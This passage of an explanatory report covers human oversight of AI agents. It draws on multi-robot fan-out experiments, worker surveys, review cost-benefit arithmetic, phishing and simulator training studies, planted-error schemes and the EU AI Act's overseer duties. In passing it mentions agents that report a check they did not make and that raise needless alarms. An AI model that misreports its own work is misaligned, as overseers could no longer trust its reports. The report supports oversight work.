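| Bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a route round nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Fan-out for the best robot ranged from 4 to 9 depending on the maze and the screen, so fan-out measured on one task is weak evidence of fan-out on another. The invoice agent might need the clerk once an hour for ordinary invoices and every five minutes for credit notes.

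Making the bouncing robots five times faster lowered fan-out. The number in motion fell from 4.4 to 1.6 because each robot reached its next obstacle sooner. If a faster model did the office agent's 20 minutes of work in 4, and each review still took 5 minutes, the clerk could supervise 1.8 agents instead of 5. The office would still finish its work sooner, but it would need more reviewing per hour.

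Beyond a certain point, adding robots lowers performance. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) gave people 4, 8 or 12 robots for a simulated search and rescue. Performance rose from 4 robots to 8 and fell from 8 to 12. As the team grew, workload rose and each robot achieved less. The researchers put the limit for direct control between 8 and 12 robots.

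*Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* reports that, with 12 robots, people who had to both explore and spot victims found only half as many victims as people who only had to spot them. They still explored about as well as people who only had to explore. The researchers concluded that exploration limited the number of robots a person could handle. The result also suggests that people kept the robots moving at the expense of watching the camera feeds. A clerk with a dozen agents might likewise restart them promptly but check their work badly, much as people in the 1993 flight simulation neglected one task for two others.

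Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on attack missions. The drones flew themselves, and people changed their plans when something unexpected happened. The average delays were:

| Delay | Average |
|---|---|
| Operator works out and sends a solution | 82 seconds |
| Drone queues while the operator helps another | 35 seconds |
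| Operator has not noticed that the drone needs help | 264 seconds |

Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all delay in quiet sessions and 72% in busy ones. The researchers recorded this kind of delay only when the operator wasn't doing another task, so most of the delay occurred while people had time to help but didn't realise they should. Clerks therefore need some free time, but that may not be enough, and an agent that stalls silently in a background window could wait a long time.

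Including the delays cut predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator. The same cuts would reduce the clerk's five agents to between 1.7 and 3.2. The 36% fall occurred with the most automated version of the software, in which drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. People struggled with a version that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. But only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit on what a person can manage, not a prediction.

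Later work suggests that the limit is still too high. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) found that the two most common formulas both overestimate fan-out. They don't distinguish between how long a robot can work alone and how long its user thinks it can, and the larger the gap, the further people fall short of the robot's potential. Olsen and Wood had already seen users redirect robots early because they didn't trust them. A clerk who checks every 5 minutes on an agent that could run for 20 can supervise only two agents instead of five. Trusting the agent too much is also a problem, because it may go wrong after 10 minutes and carry on for another 10.

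False alarms also reduce the number of agents one person can supervise. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, who worked with football-playing robots, point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that the standard formula ignores false alarms. An office agent that asks a needless question every ten minutes interrupts the clerk as often as one that needs help every ten minutes.

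### Busy agents can be wrong

Fan-out is the number of agents a person can keep working. Olsen and Goodrich treat how well the job gets done as a separate measure, and they warn that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. Similarly, an invoice agent that drafts wrong payments at full speed counts as making progress, so the formula does not show that it needs the clerk's attention.

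Careless checking raises the fan-out. By the formula, the clerk can supervise 5 agents with 5-minute reviews, 21 with 1-minute reviews, and 121 by clicking "approve" after ten seconds. All 121 agents would be busy, but the clerk would catch almost no errors. The formula is useful for error-catching only if the interaction time is the time a person needs to find a stated share of the errors, say 80%. None of the robot experiments measured this time.

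The calculation also keeps the clerk busy every minute of the day. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, the clerk with 5-minute reviews could supervise three agents instead of five, and the clerk who also needs 5 minutes to reorient could supervise two instead of three. The threshold comes from people controlling machines in real time, where a late response can be as bad as a wrong one, so it may be too strict for work that can wait a few hours. However, the formula also leaves no time for the clerk to answer the phone or deal with colleagues.

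### Tired workers and unread output

Evidence from offices comes mainly from surveys. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, reports on a BCG survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. People whose work involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose work involved little.

The press coverage isn't entirely clear about what counted as oversight. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* describes it as directly overseeing agents. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives reading and interpreting a model's text as an example of high oversight, and an agent that completes administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. If the second description is right, the strain comes from reading what the AI produced, which is most of the clerk's work.

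Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that 14% of AI users said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond their cognitive capacity. Those with several tools or agents were most at risk. According to ITPro, the share ranged from 26% in marketing to about 9% in management.

The survey's best-known result concerns the number of AI tools people use. People reported a large gain in productivity with a second tool, a smaller gain with a third, and lower productivity with a fourth. This doesn't establish a limit of three agents per person, because the number of tools someone uses can differ from the number of agents they supervise. Someone could use four chat products for the same question, or run ten agents inside one product. Low productivity may also lead people to use more tools, since those who find AI unhelpful may keep looking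 for a tool that works.

The other large survey, the Work AI Index, asked about time. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports the results from 6,000 full-time digital workers in the US, the UK and Australia, surveyed in December 2025 and January 2026. They estimated that AI saved them about 11 hours a week. They also spent 6.4 hours a week on what Glean calls "botsitting", which includes giving AI context, supervising its output, debugging, cleaning up and switching between tools.

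If respondents didn't subtract the 6.4 hours lost when they estimated the 11 hours saved, the net saving is 4.6 hours. The announcement implies that they didn't, because it describes much of the saving as lost, but they may have. Supervision is only one part of the 6.4 hours, and Glean gives no separate figure for it. Glean sells software that supplies AI with company information, and its report attributes much of the lost time to AI that lacks such information.

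Both surveys rely on people's own estimates of their effort, time and productivity. Neither counted the errors people caught or missed, so neither shows how many agents a person can safely supervise. In Glean's survey, 41% of AI users said they sometimes deliver work they couldn't explain if asked, so a low number of supervision hours may mean only that people aren't checking.

Anthropic has looked at logs as well as opinions. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the hours worked by interactive agents outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Non-technical staff would need half of their working week just to read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, sets out the weekly reading time by department, which assumes 250 words a minute:

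| Department | Hours a week to read all agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An accountant at Anthropic would therefore need more than a full working week to read the output once, and checking figures against source documents is slower than reading. Nobody has to read everything, since much of it is presumably working notes and superseded drafts. But someone who set aside eight hours a week would get through less than a fifth of the output, and would need a good way to choose what to read.

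The work of managing agents has grown too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that the share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them, rose from 10% to 22%. This figure doesn't measure hours. Managing agents is difficult partly because they signal urgency badly. One engineer compared them to children who raise the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger.

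According to the same report, agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. Anthropic calls human attention the bottleneck. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, objects that this counts somebody who has gone home for the night as a bottleneck, and Hochstein notes that the paper never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It hardly matters to an accounts department, because an idle agent costs little, and an office that hurries its reviewers to cut the waiting time may miss errors. Anthropic's staff are also unusual, since they work for the company that makes the agents and feel pressure to use them for everything.

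### When a review is worth its cost

If no one can check everything, the office has to decide which checks to keep. A review is worth, on average, the chance that the work contains an error, times the chance that the reviewer catches it, times the loss this prevents:

value of a review = error rate × hit rate × loss prevented

With a 5% error rate, a 50% chance of catching each error and a loss of $400 per error, a review saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $400, or $10. If the clerk's time costs the firm $40 an hour, a review that takes longer than 15 minutes costs more than it saves. The next table varies these assumptions, all of which are invented.

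| Situation | Error rate | Hit rate | Loss prevented | Value of a review | Time this pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 50% | $400 | $10.00 | 15 minutes |
| Firm would later recover 90% of the loss anyway | 5% | 50% | $40 | $1.00 | 90 seconds |
| Agent makes a tenth as many errors | 0.5% | 50% | $400 | $1.00 | 90 seconds |
| Same agent, and the clerk misses more because errors are rare | 0.5% | 30% | $400 | $0.60 | 54 seconds |
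| Irreversible payment to a fraudster | 0.1% | 50% | $40,000 | $20.00 | 30 minutes |

These values are upper limits because they leave out false alarms. If the clerk wrongly holds 5% of correct drafts, and each hold costs $20 in phone calls and delay, the value of each review falls by about $1. That leaves $9 at the starting point and roughly zero with the better agent, which makes a tenth as many errors, before subtracting the cost of the clerk's time.

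The rule also applies to each extra minute. If three minutes of review catch 40% of the errors and another seven raise the share to 50%, the extra seven minutes are worth $2 and cost $4.67. The clerk should stop after three and open the next draft, even though the full ten-minute review would save more than it costs.

Errors that the firm can undo need less checking than their size suggests. If the firm overpays a regular supplier by $400, the supplier will often notice and return the money, or the firm can deduct it from the next invoice. A review then prevents only the unrecoverable part of the loss and some embarrassment. For an irreversible error, the full loss goes into the formula. This is why the fraudulent payment in the table justifies half an hour of somebody's time, although it is fifty times less likely than the ordinary error.

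An average can still understate the need for stronger protection. If the firm makes 1,000 payments a year of the kind in the last row, it has a 63% chance of losing $40,000 to fraud at least once that year without reviews. Reviews that catch half of the frauds are well worth their $20 each, but they only lower that chance to 39%, and a small firm might not survive such a loss.

Repeating the same check would help only a little, because a clerk who has missed a well-made forgery once will probably miss it again. Adding a different kind of check works better, such as phoning the supplier on the number already on file. If the call stopped nine in ten of the frauds that the review missed, the yearly chance of a loss would fall to about 5%.

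The hit rate is the hardest number to find for any of these calculations. An office can estimate losses from its accounts and error rates from a careful audit of a random sample, but it will probably have to guess the hit rate. The managers' result of finding only 41% of the planted errors is a reason to guess low.

### A limit in minutes

No study has established a safe number of agents per office worker. The robot experiments give an upper limit for agents that keep needing attention. If each agent works for 20 minutes and each review takes 5 minutes, a sensible limit is two or three agents. The limit should be lower if the agents' work is hard to check.

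For agents that produce a queue of finished work, limiting checking time makes more sense than limiting the number of agents, because one agent may produce 300 drafts in a morning and another three. The office would time a proper review and assign no more reviews than fit into about 70% of the available hours. The 70% figure is borrowed from machine operators, so the office should treat it as a first guess and lower it if clerks begin to miss known errors. The remaining 30% would have to include breaks, because people approving a coding agent's actions refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

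Seventy percent of a four-hour morning is 168 minutes. The clerk's 300 drafts take a minute each to check, or five hours in total, so the clerk was over the limit with just one agent. The office can have the clerk check the 168 drafts where a review is most useful, such as those with large sums, new suppliers or changed bank details. It could release most of the other 132 after spot-checking a few and accept some small losses, or it could hold them until the afternoon or give them to a colleague. If the office then adds a second agent whose 50 drafts each morning all need checking, the clerk can check only 118 of the first agent's.

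## Training staff to catch rare errors: phishing and simulator studies

Since the clerk can check only so many drafts, the office may hope that training will make each check more effective. That training could be a manager telling clerks to be careful, a course on how agents tend to fail, or practice on drafts with known errors, where clerks learn straight away which errors they missed.

Phishing training is the closest large-scale test of whether ordinary employees can learn to catch rare errors. A phishing email poses as a genuine message to get the reader to click a link or hand over a password. Like an agent's error, it is rare and plausible, and it arrives while people are busy with something else.

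### Phishing emails at a hospital

Each month for eight months in 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent a fake phishing email to 19,789 employees, including nurses, doctors and finance staff. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed who clicked. The centre had randomly assigned employees to five groups. In the control group, those who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four, they saw a page of tips or an interactive exercise, either general or tailored to the email they had clicked on.

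The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The table shows five of the ten emails, with a simple average for the four training groups.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
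| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Almost a third of trained employees still clicked on the message about vacation policy.

The 1.7 points are the average effect of the programme on everyone in the training groups, including people who had seen no training page because they had not yet clicked. The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose steadily from about 10% in the first month to 56% in the eighth, so on average somewhat under a third of the people in the training groups had seen any training when an email arrived. If the programme changed only their behaviour, the effect on them was perhaps 6 points, which is still small compared with the differences between emails.

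Over half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who were sent one but never finished it.

Ho and colleagues do not settle whether the exercise taught people something or whether the people who finished it were already more careful. They lean towards the first explanation, because people who completed a page of tips showed no such benefit. But people had to answer every question to finish the exercise, and they completed exercises less often than tip pages, so completing an exercise may be a better sign that someone is careful than completing a tip page.

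Employees also had to take an online security course every year. Those who had finished it within the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who were overdue for it. A compulsory annual course about AI agents would probably not help much either.

The click rates can't be used as the clerk's miss rate. Some people who didn't click may never have read the email, and the study has no count of the genuine emails people wrongly avoided. A clerk reviewing payments also has more reason to look for mistakes than a nurse clearing an inbox.

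### Why other phishing studies found larger effects

Many earlier studies reported that phishing training worked well, but Ho and colleagues point out that these mostly tested volunteers in laboratories, who had agreed to pay attention. In one of those studies, people spent 15 minutes on the training. The hospital staff in Ho's study could close the training page and get back to work, and they usually did.

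Some workplace studies also reported falling click rates but had no untrained group for comparison. Going by the hospital's results, an employer that sent the vacation email in January and the login email in June could see its click rate fall from 31% to 3% even if no one had learned anything.

Randomised workplace trials have been much less encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training people who clicked on a fake email did not make them more resistant, and may have made them more susceptible. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped slightly. But according to Ho and colleagues, an email that only warned of consequences for failing the next test worked just as well, so the training may have helped by reminding people that phishing exists.

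The effects of training also fade. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which security quiz scores improved after training but returned to their old level within four or five months. In another study, the improvement disappeared after one month.

Lain and colleagues did find that when staff could report suspicious emails, the company detected new phishing campaigns quickly, and staff kept reporting over long periods. This works because an attacker sends the same message to many people, and only a few of them need to notice and report it. Agents' errors can also repeat. An agent that misreads one credit note from a supplier will probably misread the next, so a clerk who catches the mistake should have an easy way to warn everyone who reviews that agent's work.

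### Letting trainees see the aid fail

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulated spacecraft to compare warning people that a system can fail with letting them experience a failure. An automated aid detected faults in the life-support system, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. Participants could check a diagnosis by opening tank levels, flow rates and graphs, and they had two small side tasks to keep them busy. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could be wrong.

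In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also let some trainees experience failures of the diagnostic aid. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned that it could fail. The training reduced complacency but did not guarantee that people would reject a false diagnosis.

The improvement was also narrow. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that, in an earlier version of this work, trainees who had encountered wrong diagnoses monitored the system no more closely when the aid gave no alarm. In their own experiment, the aid instead gave half the participants no alarm for two of ten faults during training. The table shows what happened afterwards.

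| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

People who practised with missed alarms learned to look for missing alarms, but they were no less likely to accept wrong diagnoses. Similarly, an office clerk who has practised with duplicate invoices the agent failed to flag may start looking for duplicates but still accept the agent's recommendation to pay a new bank account.

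The people who had only been warned had nearly caught up with the others by the second missed alarm. Most had just missed a fault, and they apparently learned from it what the others had learned in training. A clerk who approves a wrong payment may never find out, so an office can't count on staff learning the same lesson from real failures.

A larger experiment gives the best evidence that one failure can help. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students use a similar aid in sessions of about two hours. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 2 of these 44 students accepted it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the other 44 (20.4%). The early failure lowered students' trust, which slowly recovered as the aid kept getting things right, but they continued to check its diagnoses almost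 completely.

Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Four of the five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen, and three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it was much too low. So training may get a clerk to open the purchase order but not to take in the figure on it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since early failures made errors rarer but didn't end them. All the tests took place on the same day as the failures, so they don't show whether people would still check a month later.

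### Fake weapons and bursts of frequent targets

Airports let their security staff practise on the job with threat image projection, a system that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners get immediate feedback, and the system records their hit rate. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening.

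Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fake weapons inserted into X-ray images. They may catch fewer real ones, because a screener could raise their score by learning to spot unrealistic fakes. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged 34% to have a visible flaw or show an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

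A high score on planted targets therefore doesn't prove that someone is good at the real task. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different test, so it doesn't contradict the 88%, but it is a reason for caution.

Fake weapons may also help by making targets less rare, which should reduce the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including making them work more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that raised the hit rate was inserting a short burst of images, half of which contained a target, and telling people after each answer whether they were right. Afterwards, people found more of the rare targets in the ordinary images, but they also raised more false alarms.

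In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) repeated this with 102 students looking for a T among Ls. Each student did two sets of 250 ordinary trials without feedback, and 25 trials in each set contained a T. One of the sets also came with 50 extra trials with feedback. Some students got these in a single burst, with a T in half of them. Others got them scattered among the ordinary trials, with a T in every one.

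Both methods raised the hit rate on ordinary trials, and this time false alarms stayed below about 2%. People took 8% longer to decide that a T was absent, which suggests that they searched more carefully. Scattered practice therefore seems to work as well as a burst of practice, and it would let an office track a clerk's performance over the whole day.

When students had to look for either a T or an O, the extra trials again helped most with whichever letter had appeared in them more often. A further experiment suggested that the extra trials worked by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. If so, a clerk might need a steady supply of planted errors, because the benefit could fade once errors became rare again.

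Planting cases with known answers may not work better than adding a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

### Courses about AI

Courses that explain how AI works and fails are easier to arrange than planted errors. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching users what systems can and cannot do, and giving them plain summaries of how well a model is likely to perform. The paper is a proposal, however, and recent trials have mostly measured attitudes or study habits instead of how many errors people caught.

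In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about language models by playing the part of one in training. The 141 who did this rated their own knowledge of AI at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for the 133 in the control group, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. But trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 with the exercise and from 4.91 to 4.54 without it.

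Neither result shows that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who trusts AI less may reject more of its correct answers as well as more of its errors. The clerk would then hold more payments, both correct and incorrect, without getting better at telling them apart. That could still be worthwhile where missed errors are expensive, but the office would have to deal with more false alarms.

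*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of a workshop for school pupils, came closer to testing error detection. It tested, among other things, whether pupils would accept a suggested prompt that left out information needed for a science task. The results suggest that a brief workshop can improve how pupils use a language model. But the researchers assigned whole classes instead of individual pupils, tested the pupils only two days later, and did not test whether they could apply what they had learned to other tasks.

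Getting good answers from an AI doesn't seem to teach people to find errors on their own. In a four-week study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), people judged claims more accurately while discussing them with an AI. But their accuracy on new claims, which they judged afterwards without the AI, declined over the four weeks. An office should be wary of a course in which an AI explains every mistake before the clerk has tried to find it.

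The three approaches therefore have quite different support:

| Approach | Evidence that people catch more errors | How long it lasts | New kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people to be careful | Weak; reminders helped slightly with phishing, but most warned simulator users overlooked the first missing alarm | Not established | Not established |
| Teaching how a system or threat works | Better quiz scores, but little benefit in workplace phishing trials | Quiz gains lasted from under one month to under five | Not established |
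| Practice with failures | Good in small laboratory studies | At least a session of about two hours | Little or no benefit |

Practice looks like the most promising training for clerks, but a course beforehand could still be useful. If clerks have never heard that an agent may report a check it didn't make, they won't know what to learn from the first example.

### Planting errors among the invoices

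An office could adapt the airport system by adding drafts with planted errors to the clerk's queue. For example, the software could copy a payment from last year and change the amount, the bank account or the purchase order. After the clerk approved or held the payment, a message would identify the error and show the evidence for it.

Suppose the clerk has 168 minutes for checking, as before, and takes a minute per draft. The office plants eight drafts with errors each day, and each takes a minute to check plus half a minute for feedback. This uses 12 minutes, so the clerk checks 156 real drafts instead of 168. If one real draft in 200 is wrong, about one in 19 of all the drafts the clerk checks would contain an error, including the planted ones.

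The next table shows the results over 220 working days. The numbers are invented, and each real error caught saves $400.

| | No planted errors | Planted errors, small benefit | Planted errors, large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real drafts checked a day | 168 | 156 | 156 |
| Hit rate on real errors | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Real errors caught a year | 74 | 86 | 103 |
| Extra saving a year | – | $4,800 | $11,600 |

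Someone also has to prepare 1,760 planted errors a year. At five minutes each and $40 an hour, this costs about $5,900, so the scheme pays for itself only with the large benefit. Reusing the agent's real past mistakes would cut the cost. No study has measured how much planted errors would raise a clerk's hit rate on invoices, so an office would have to try planting errors and compare hit rates.

Using planted errors only to measure the hit rate takes much less time. At two a day, the office would have 100 results after ten weeks. If the clerk caught 40 of them, the hit rate would be 40%, give or take about ten percentage points. This would take the clerk three minutes a day, plus a little over eight hours in total to prepare the errors. As long as the planted errors resemble the real ones, the office could then use the measured rate instead of a guess to decide which reviews are worth the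 time.

The software must make it impossible to pay a planted draft, even if the clerk approves it. It should also reveal that the error was planted as soon as the clerk puts the draft on hold, before the clerk phones a supplier about an invoice that doesn't exist. When an error is real, the software should make that clear, because planted errors outnumber real ones by ten to one in the example and a clerk could easily assume that a strange bank account is just another test.

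Offices should tell clerks about the scheme before it starts. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees welcomed fake phishing emails as a chance to learn, but also studies in which such tests caused stress and made people less confident. UC San Diego Health assured its staff that their results would not affect their employment. An office that ties pay to the share of planted errors caught would give clerks a reason to hold every doubtful draft, so it should at least count their false alarms. Telling clerks about the tests does not necessarily remove the benefit. Becker's students saw feedback only on the extra trials, which must have made those trials fairly obvious, but they still did better on the ordinary ones.

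Because practice transfers poorly, the planted errors should cover many types, including duplicates the agent failed to flag, bad recommendations and missing discounts. The office could also hold one type back for three months and then plant it for the first time. If clerks catch most of the familiar errors but few of the new ones, they have learned to spot particular types of error more than to check the agent's work in general.

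## The European Union's requirement that overseers be competent

Offices can currently choose whether to plant errors, limit workloads or train their clerks, but European law will soon require part of this for some uses of AI. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. From December 2027, organisations that use a "high-risk" system, such as one that ranks job applicants, will have to put competent people in charge of overseeing it. This duty probably won't cover the invoice agent.

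### What Articles 14, 26 and 4 require

The Act divides responsibility between a system's provider, usually the company that develops and sells it, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 is about design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
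- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires deployers to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to make sure they get the "necessary support". It sets no minimum hours of training, time per decision or hit rate, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

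Article 4 deals with AI literacy, roughly the knowledge and skills people need to use AI in an informed way. It applies to AI systems at every level of risk, so it covers the clerk who supervises the invoice agent.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Its list of amendments skips from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27, so Articles 14 and 26 keep their wording. But the dates on which they apply have changed, and Article 4 is now weaker.

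| Duty | Original Act | After the amendment | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Ensure a sufficient level among staff, as far as possible | Take measures to support its development | Yes, in the new wording |
| Oversight of high-risk uses such as recruitment (Articles 14 and 26) | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 | No |
| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products (Articles 14 and 26) | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028, with some exceptions | No |

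The new Article 4 adds that employers need not guarantee any particular level of literacy for any individual. According to the amendment's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms. Trials of phishing training and AI courses suggest that the weaker wording may make little difference to how many errors staff catch. Article 26 is still stricter for high-risk systems, because it requires the overseer to have the necessary competence.

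Legislators postponed the high-risk rules mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management for providers. The amendment also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which should help employers work out what "necessary support" means.

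Some employers may never have to comply. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model. A private employer could therefore buy a ranking agent in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and have no duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

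Replacing the language model inside an agent might count as a significant change, but the passage explaining the exemption gives no examples. Other laws apply in the meantime, such as EU data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people.

### An HR officer and a ranking agent

Suppose a company receives 200 applications for a job. An agent scores each one from 0 to 100 and ranks them, and an HR officer decides whom to interview.

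This agent would almost certainly be high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines classify tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk.

The agent can still be high-risk if the officer makes the final decision. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a system can be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance, even if a recruiter formally decides. The Act exempts some preparatory tools, but never systems that profile people, according to Cuatrecasas, another law firm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the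 EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The next table translates the duties into things the officer might need. The examples are one reasonable reading of the Act, not official requirements.

| Duty | What the HR officer might need | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and monitoring | Test results showing where the agent ranks badly, such as career breaks or foreign degrees | Provider |
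| Awareness of automation bias | A screen that shows some applications before their scores | Provider |
| Interpretation | An explanation of whether a score of 72 is really better than 70 | Provider |
| Override and stop | Controls for changing the ranking and holding back rejection emails | Provider |
| Competence | Knowledge of the job and of discrimination law | Employer |
| Training | Practice with this agent, including some bad rankings | Employer |
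| Authority | Permission to use those controls without asking the manager who wants the post filled | Employer |
| Support | Enough time to read applications, and a colleague to consult | Employer |

An employer will probably be most tempted to cut the officer's time. At three minutes each, reading all 200 applications takes ten hours. If the officer has two hours, they can read 40. If they make the obvious choice and read the top 40, good applicants further down will be rejected without anyone looking at them.

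The officer could instead read the top 20 and a random 20 of the other 180. If the agent has wrongly placed nine good applicants among those 180, the sample has about a 66% chance of including at least one. Finding one would be a reason to read more before the rejections go out. The Act doesn't mention random samples, but an officer who sees only the top of the list can hardly watch for anomalies lower down.

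Article 26 also requires the employer to monitor the agent, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the agent.

### Why the invoice agent probably falls outside

Annex III doesn't list matching invoices or paying suppliers. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of what the list covers. The high-risk rules are meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so the risk of paying $40,000 to a fraudster doesn't bring the invoice agent under them. The firm has to support the clerk's AI literacy, but the Act doesn't require it to give the clerk enough time, authority or skill to catch the fraud.

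An office could turn its software agent into a high-risk system without realizing it. Suppose a manager asks a general-purpose agent that usually handles invoices, and was not sold as a recruitment tool, to rank applicants for a clerk's job. Under Article 25, an employer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can become its provider. Once the high-risk rules apply, the employer would be responsible for the Article 14 design duties as well as for appointing a competent overseer. The agent's original maker normally has to provide information and technical access, but not if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

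### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms and public policy, doubts that rules like these protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most rely on abilities people don't have. Overseers often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong and may make its results worse when they overrule it.

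Green's more serious criticism is that such policies legitimise flawed systems. A public body might hesitate to use an algorithm that it knows to be unreliable, but if a person reviews each result, the algorithm seems safe enough to adopt, even though the reviewer can't correct most of its mistakes. When it harms someone, the reviewer may then take the blame instead of the people who built or bought it. Green proposes that public bodies justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

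The recruitment agent could raise the same problem if a company knows that it underrates applicants with career breaks but uses it anyway because an HR officer checks the ranking. Article 14's wording on automation bias offers little protection, since an officer can be aware of automation bias and still follow the agent. Most simulator users overlooked the first missing alarm even after being warned that the aid could fail. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly object in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that governance rules list what overseers must do but rarely address whether they realistically can.

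Article 26 requires employers to appoint overseers who have the necessary training, authority and support. An employer that doesn't can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An HR department can cite this requirement to argue for more hours or a better review screen.

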